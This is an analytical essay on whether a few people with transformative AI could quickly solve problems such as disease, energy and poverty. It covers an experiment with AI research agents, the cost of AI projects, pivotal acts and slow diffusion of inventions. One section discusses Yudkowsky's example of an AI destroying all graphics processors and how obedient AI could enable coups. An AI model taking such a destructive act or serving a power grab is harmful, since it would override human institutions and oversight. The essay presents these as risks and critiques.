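AI agents already beat people at some research tasks with a clear score, such as making a small language model train faster. Much research has no such score, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for AI use and separate credits for running experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' results as if they were conference submissions. Ordinary reviewers can be unreliable. When a leading AI conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

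The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers but gave up on them after tests on small or artificial data sets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The other AI systems they had review their drafts never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. One repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

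Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Newer models might do better. But the failures involve skills that an AI would need for premise 4 to hold with only a few people in charge, such as noticing that an approach isn't working or that a result isn't good enough. In the Bun project, Sumner supplied much of this judgement himself. The argument assumes that a transformative AI would have this judgement, so the experiment is better evidence that no such AI existed in mid-2026 than that a small team couldn't use one.

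### What a leading project costs, and how long it leads

Building a leading AI is still very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024. About 90% of that computing went to experiments and other development, and about 10% to the final training of released models. Staff numbers at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A small group with one good idea would therefore need either enormous funds or a method as cheap as the one Byrnes expects.

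The computing needed to match an existing model falls quickly. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, more efficient algorithms have reduced it by a factor of about 700. But this also helps a project's rivals. There is also evidence that many improvements in algorithms work best in very large models. If so, a small project that improved its algorithms would still need a large computer to get the full benefit.

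AI developers' leads over their competitors have been short. GPT-4 was at or near the top for about a year after its release in March 2023, but since then a new leader has usually appeared every few months. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download and run, were on average about three months behind the best models overall. Public comparisons may understate the lead, because companies use some models internally before releasing them. For example, OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results came from an unreleased model.

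A short lead could also matter more if AI research sped up. If progress became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace. Rivals might still catch up in three months, but until then the leading project would have much more capable AI.

A team that only wants to cure a disease doesn't need a lead over its rivals, because a rival with an equally good AI wouldn't stop it. It also doesn't have to build the AI itself. Sumner's costs show that a small company could afford to rent a large number of AI workers for a few days. A shortage of computing to rent might still limit a project that wanted millions of copies for several years, especially if thousands of other teams wanted them too.

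### Few people in charge of a large project

A project run by a few people can still be large, as the Manhattan Project was. A modern AI project depends on many thousands of people outside its own staff. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, has more than 80,000 employees and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML that each contain over 100,000 parts. AI projects also depend on electricity companies, builders and local governments. Local opposition to data centres in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

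A small team could buy most of the help it needs. Small drug companies with a few dozen employees already pay outside laboratories to run experiments, factories to make their compounds and specialist firms to organise trials. An AI could write the instructions, compare the bids and monitor the results, so ten people could plausibly direct a programme that now needs hundreds of managers and scientists. The laboratories and factories would still do the physical work, so their capacity would limit how much the project could do.

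However, a project can't simply buy a government's permission. A team could design a drug without a regulator, but it would need the regulator's approval to lawfully test the drug on patients or sell it. It would also need hospitals and volunteers. Premise 4 is therefore plausible if it means that a few people could choose and direct the work, but not if it means that they could do it without outsiders.

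Even directing the AI would be hard. Suppose ten people supervise a million copies that think at ten times human speed. In a day, each copy does the equivalent of 240 hours of human work. If the ten people each spend eight hours checking the results, they have about 0.3 seconds for each copy. They would have to let other copies do nearly all the checking, as Sumner did, and look only at summaries and a few samples. This could work if the AI reliably did what they wanted, which the argument assumes. But they could still ask for the wrong thing and not notice for some time.

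### Pivotal acts and the danger of concentrated power

The boldest version of premise 4 involves a pivotal act, a single action made possible by advanced AI that greatly and lastingly changes humanity's prospects. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that the first group able to control a powerful AI might have to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He used the example to indicate how much power such an act might require, and did not propose doing it.

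A pivotal act depends on far more of the original four-step argument than a cure does. The team would have to act before its rivals had comparable AI, and the AI would need some way to affect the whole world without most people's cooperation. If this required new machines, they would also have to work with little testing. Yudkowsky thinks such an act may be necessary because a less careful group would otherwise build a dangerous AI soon afterwards. But an agreement between governments to control chips and data centres could serve the same purpose, and it would be easier to enforce the more computing power dangerous AI requires.

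Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act is harmful. Other companies and countries would have good reason to fear a group that intended to impose its will on them, so they might hide their own work or race to get ahead. The group would also have strong reasons to keep secrets, which would make it harder for outsiders to notice its mistakes.

Concentrated power could be dangerous even if the team had no such plan. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and other workers, who can refuse orders. If obedient AI could replace those workers, a few people could seize power without persuading many others to help. Such AI would also let a few people run a research programme without a large staff.

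A medical project could reduce the danger by letting outside inspectors see what its AI was doing, dividing control between several organisations and limiting the AI to medical work. These safeguards would involve more people and might slow the project down, but probably not by enough to matter much when it already had to wait years for clinical trials.

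## From a working invention to a solved problem

A team with an approved drug would still have to get it to the people who have the disease. Premise 5 is that a problem is mostly solved once an invention works. Some inventions have spread within a few years, but others, including very good ones, have taken half a century.

### Why American factories took so long to electrify

The standard example of slow diffusion is the electric motor. *The Dynamo and the Computer*, by the economic historian Paul David (1990), compared it with the computer to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Thomas Edison had a practical light bulb in 1879, and power stations opened in London and New York soon afterwards. Yet around 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to David's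 figures as quoted in fasterplease's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts electricity's share of factory power at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

The design of factory buildings contributed a lot to the delay. A steam engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Factories therefore stacked many floors around one huge engine, according to History News Network. The walls had to be strong enough to support the shafts, and owners had to put machines where the belts could reach them. At first, most owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the same shafting, which left the factory much as it was. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, on a single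 floor in a lighter building, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

Switching to an electric factory usually meant building a new one while the old one still worked. Suppose a steam-powered factory costs $100 a day to run. An electric one would cost $80 a day to run, plus $30 a day in interest and wear on the new building. An owner who has already paid for the steam factory would lose $10 a day by switching, so it makes sense to wait until the old factory wears out. Electricity also had to become cheaper, which happened after about 1914 as large regional power companies replaced factories' own generators.

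The gains were large when they finally came. For about three decades, American manufacturers' output from a given amount of labour and capital had grown by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright don't attribute all of this to motors. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so firms had more reason to use workers efficiently.

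An AI in 1880 might have designed the single-storey factory decades sooner. But most owners would still have had a working steam factory, and replacing it would not have been worthwhile unless the new one was much cheaper to run. If the electric factory in the example cost $60 a day to run instead of $80, the owner would gain $10 a day by rebuilding immediately. How fast an invention spreads therefore depends partly on how good it is, which is the main reason to think that an AI's inventions might spread faster than earlier ones.

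### Whether AI would follow the same pattern

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that AI will also take decades to change society. They set out their case in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, and clarified it later that year in their newsletter of the same name. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they do expect large effects. They divide the process into four steps: developers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt.

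They argue that many of the limits on these steps lie outside the AI, so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, American air traffic controllers still depend on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks. The argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

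They also distinguish deployment, which is making a tool available, from diffusion, which is people using it. OpenAI can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a typical day. In the original essay, they cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

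AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions, when the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to buy software that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, but its doctors can start asking a chatbot about their patients immediately. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys probably counted different things, but the gap shows that the two sides disagree even about how much AI is used now.

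A more important part of the reply is that AI can do some of the work of adoption itself. People had to build workplaces around earlier machines, whereas an AI can fit into an office much as a new assistant does. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help them use its models, and a more capable AI could presumably do that job. It could also train the staff and write the software that connects it to a company's records.

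The AI Futures Project also expects superintelligent AI to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This is less convincing, because officials and residents often object for reasons that better arguments would not change. A regulator may fear being blamed for a disaster, and neighbours may not want a power line. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises writers who treat AGI as a universal solvent for human institutions. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers than office work, since companies would have to build robots and refit factories.

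Other critics object to the comparison with electricity altogether. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that earlier technologies helped people think, while AI does the thinking, so it may belong in a category of its own. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison, because people whose muscles were no longer needed could still use their brains. But oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", because a slow transformation can still be unlike any before it. This is a reasonable defence of calling AI abnormal, but it gives up the claim that the results would come quickly.

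### Adoption in 2026

Figures for 2026 show AI spreading steadily through American business. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a regular US Census Bureau survey. Large companies are further ahead. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that saw any effect on their profits stayed at 37%.

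These figures fit David's account, in which people buy new machines years before they reorganise their work around them. They also fit a technology that is not very useful yet. A firm that has to check everything an AI produces may save little by using it, but might adopt an AI that could do the whole job reliably. Low use of present AI is therefore weak evidence about how quickly people would take up a transformative AI's inventions.

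Better evidence comes from inventions that already work well. A packet of oral rehydration salts, dissolved in clean water, costs a few cents and prevents most deaths from diarrhoea. Doctors have known this since about 1970. Yet fewer than half of the young children with diarrhoea receive the salts, and the disease still kills more than 400,000 of them a year.

Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues investigated why healthcare providers fail to prescribe the salts in a 2024 study in India. They sent actors posing as the fathers of sick children to more than 2,000 providers. Providers often knew that the salts were the right treatment but thought parents didn't want them. This mistaken belief explained about 42% of the failures to prescribe them, while running out of stock explained only 6%. When an actor said he liked the salts, providers prescribed them much more often.

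Half a century after doctors recognised this invention as excellent, more than half of the children who need it still go without, which counts against premise 5. But much of the obstacle was a simple misunderstanding, which an AI that advised parents by phone might correct quite cheaply.

### The moon and the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the moon had not managed to improve life in its ghettos (Yaqub, 2015). Nelson thought that governments' decision to spend their money on the moon was only part of the answer, because people had failed to solve some problems even though they tried hard and would have been well paid for success.

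Nelson (2002) argued in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that knowledge advances fastest where people can run clear experiments and copy what works. Sailors learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. They could use this knowledge because lime juice was much the same on every ship and easy to take correctly.

In schools, by contrast, a teaching method that succeeds in one classroom often fails in the next, and researchers can't always say what the method consisted of. Part of the success may have come from the teacher or the other children, and the lasting effects may take many years to appear. Nelson doubted that teaching had improved much in a century, and in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011) he still used education as his example of a field with little progress.

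Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson turned this contrast into three rules in *Nature* in 2008. They wanted to identify problems suited to a "technological fix", a phrase that the physicist Alvin Weinberg had made popular in 1966. Weinberg had asked how many social problems engineers could turn into technical ones, so that nobody had to persuade large numbers of people to behave differently. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out the rules:

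- The technology must contain most of what connects the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge its effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial standards.
- Research is most likely to help when it improves a standard technology that already exists.

Vaccination meets all three conditions. The vaccine provides nearly all of the protection, so it succeeds even in a badly run health system. People can count the cases of disease before and after. Scientists have had a basic method to improve since Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796. Teaching reading meets none of the conditions, because so much depends on the teacher, the child and the home, and experts still disagree about which method is best.

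AI might change which problems meet the rules. An AI tutor could give the same lesson in a million homes and record exactly what it did, which would give teaching the standard technology it has lacked. Researchers could then test and copy a teaching method almost as they do a medicine. In a World Bank trial in Nigeria, students who used a chatbot after school for six weeks improved their English more than those who did not. However, teachers supervised the sessions, an AI tutor can't make a child attend, and nobody yet knows whether the gains will last.

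### Measles: a disease with a cheap vaccine

Few problems suit a technological fix better than measles. American regulators licensed a vaccine in 1963. According to Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, measles killed more than 2.6 million people worldwide that year and 95,000 in 2017, a fall of about 96%. In this case, a working invention largely solved the problem.

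In 2000, 37 years after the measles vaccine became available, the disease still killed nearly 800,000 people. The World Health Organization estimates that it killed about 95,000 in 2024, although a dose costs poor countries only a dollar or two. Health workers have to keep the vaccine cold, carry it to remote places, inject it and come back to give a second dose.

Measles is also so infectious that each case infects roughly 15 other people in a population without immunity. An outbreak stops only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, so more than 14 in every 15 people, or about 93%, must be immune. Two doses protect about 97% of those who receive them, so about 96% of people need both. In 2024, only about 76% of the world's children received both.

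The AI Futures Project's argument about bold users is reversed for measles, because the last few families to accept the vaccine determine whether the disease disappears. Money isn't the only obstacle. Canada can easily afford the vaccine, but it lost its measles-free status in 2025 after a year of continuous spread, mostly among unvaccinated people.

A disease that doesn't spread from person to person would be easier to deal with in this respect. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would help each patient who took it, whatever everyone else did, and patients' families would demand it. Even so, doctors would have to find and treat tens of millions of people, most of them in poor and middle-income countries.

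### Clean energy

Clean energy also meets the rules fairly well. A solar panel produces electricity wherever there is sun, a meter measures how much, and engineers have been improving the same basic design since the 1950s. The price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Solar power grew from about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 to about 7% in 2024.

Smil argues that whole energy systems change much more slowly. By his estimates, coal supplied about 5% of the world's energy in 1840 and did not reach half until about 1900. Oil passed 5% around 1915 and took some sixty years to reach about 40%. Natural gas passed 5% around 1930 and still supplies only about a quarter. Each fuel needed its own mines or wells, ships or pipelines, and engines and furnaces that could burn it. Electricity has a similar problem. It provides only about a fifth of the energy that people finally use, and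 cheap electricity can't heat a house with a gas boiler until someone replaces the boiler.

A single country can move faster. In 1974 the French government decided to generate most of its electricity from nuclear power, whose share rose from about 8% then to about three quarters by 1990. France had a state-owned electricity company, a reactor design that already worked and a government that could overrule local opponents. An AI that invented a cheap fusion reactor would at best put a country in France's position at the start of its programme. Sixteen years is fast by Smil's standards, but much longer than the "few years" optimists have in mind.

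New power stations also need a connection to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American project completed in 2023 took about five years from requesting a connection to starting commercial operation, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008. An AI could shorten the part of the delay that comes from engineers calculating how each new plant would affect the rest of the grid. But workers would still have to build substations, and a large transformer can take two to four years to arrive.

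Long power lines can take even longer because they cross so many people's land. The developers of SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, proposed it in 2006 and did not begin building until 2023. They spent most of those seventeen years on permits, route changes and lawsuits. Better engineering would have done little to shorten the delay.

Generation accounts for a little over half of what American customers pay for electricity, and most of the rest pays for the wires. If an AI's invention made generation free, customers would benefit enormously but still have to pay almost half of their current bills.

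### Poverty

Poverty fits the rules worst. A poor family may lack land, schooling, good health, a road to the nearest market or a government that doesn't steal, and no single device supplies all of these. People also disagree about what counts as success.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei is less confident about poverty than about biology, mainly because economies are intrinsically complex and involve many human constraints, including corruption. He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He thinks this could bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in five to ten years.

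The arithmetic supports only the later date. Average income in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000 a year. Growth of 20% a year would raise it to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, which is close to China's level. If the 20% refers to total output and the population grows by 2.5% a year, the ten-year figure falls to under $10,000. China, the best-known success, averaged about 10% a year during its three fastest decades, so the scenario requires a whole region to grow twice as fast.

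The most direct remedy for poverty is money, which needs no invention. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. If they fall short by an average of about $1 a day, closing the gap would take around $290 billion a year, not counting the cost of finding the right people and getting the money to them. That is less than half a percent of rich countries' output. The real cost would probably be lower, because the $3 line adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. Rich countries could therefore, in principle, have ended extreme poverty without AI, and have chosen not to. AI-driven growth would make this easier to afford, but voters and governments would still have to agree to pay for it.

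### Inventions that need less cooperation

Optimists can accept all these delays and still argue that a better invention would have avoided many of them. Sarewitz similarly told ASU News that technologies which meet the rules are powerful because they can better overcome political and organisational obstacles. On this view, a transformative AI could look for a solution that needed less cooperation instead of having to persuade people to cooperate.

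Jenner's smallpox vaccine was more than 150 years old when the World Health Organization began an intensified eradication campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred only ten years later. Two small inventions helped a great deal. Freeze-dried vaccine could survive for weeks in tropical heat, and a two-pronged needle let villagers give vaccinations after a few minutes' training. The campaign also needed tens of thousands of workers to find each outbreak and vaccinate everyone around it. An AI could look for similar improvements to the measles vaccine. Researchers are already testing a patch that a volunteer could press onto a child's skin, and a version that needed no refrigeration would remove much of the remaining work.

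Drugs can sometimes replace a change in behaviour, as Weinberg hoped. Doctors spent decades advising people to eat less, with little success. After new weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide came into wide use, the share of American adults with obesity fell from 39.9% in 2022 to 37% in 2025, according to Gallup's surveys. The decline may have other causes, but it followed years of increases, and it didn't require anyone to redesign cities or the food industry.

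The mobile phone is the usual example from poor countries. Many African countries never built a telephone line to most homes, and people bought mobile phones instead. One company could put up a mast and serve a whole town. Governments still had to license the radio frequencies and, in many countries, end a state monopoly, but they didn't have to run the service well. In 2007, a phone company in Kenya launched M-Pesa, a service for sending money by text message, and most households were using it within a few years. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that it had lifted about 194,000 households out of poverty, which is a great achievement for one invention but only about 2% of Kenya's households.

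Solar panels may also be letting people get electricity without waiting for the government to repair the grid. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, a very large amount for a country of its size, mostly because families and businesses were tired of high prices and power cuts. But customers who leave the grid stop paying for it, so those who can't afford panels have to cover more of its cost.

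This argument works best when the person who benefits can buy and use the invention without anyone else's cooperation. That is true of a phone, a solar panel and many medicines. It is less true of a power line or an honest court, which serve many people at once and need their agreement or at least their obedience. A transformative AI could probably make some of these harder problems easier by inventing things that people can adopt individually. For example, a cheap battery that stored solar energy from summer until winter would make many power lines unnecessary.

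Even a convenient invention can fail where people resist it. A volunteer can give the oral polio vaccine as a couple of drops, without a needle, and it has helped reduce polio cases by more than 99% since 1988. The eradication campaign was supposed to finish by 2000, but the wild virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where some parents distrust the vaccine and armed groups have murdered the people who deliver it.

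The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread from a vaccinated child to others and protect some children whose parents never agreed to it. An AI could design a vaccine that did this much more effectively and so needed hardly any cooperation. But people could not refuse it, and a mistake in its design would be hard to reverse. In places where too few children are immune, the weakened polio virus has occasionally kept spreading until it regained the ability to cause paralysis. In most recent years, these strains have paralysed more children than the wild virus.
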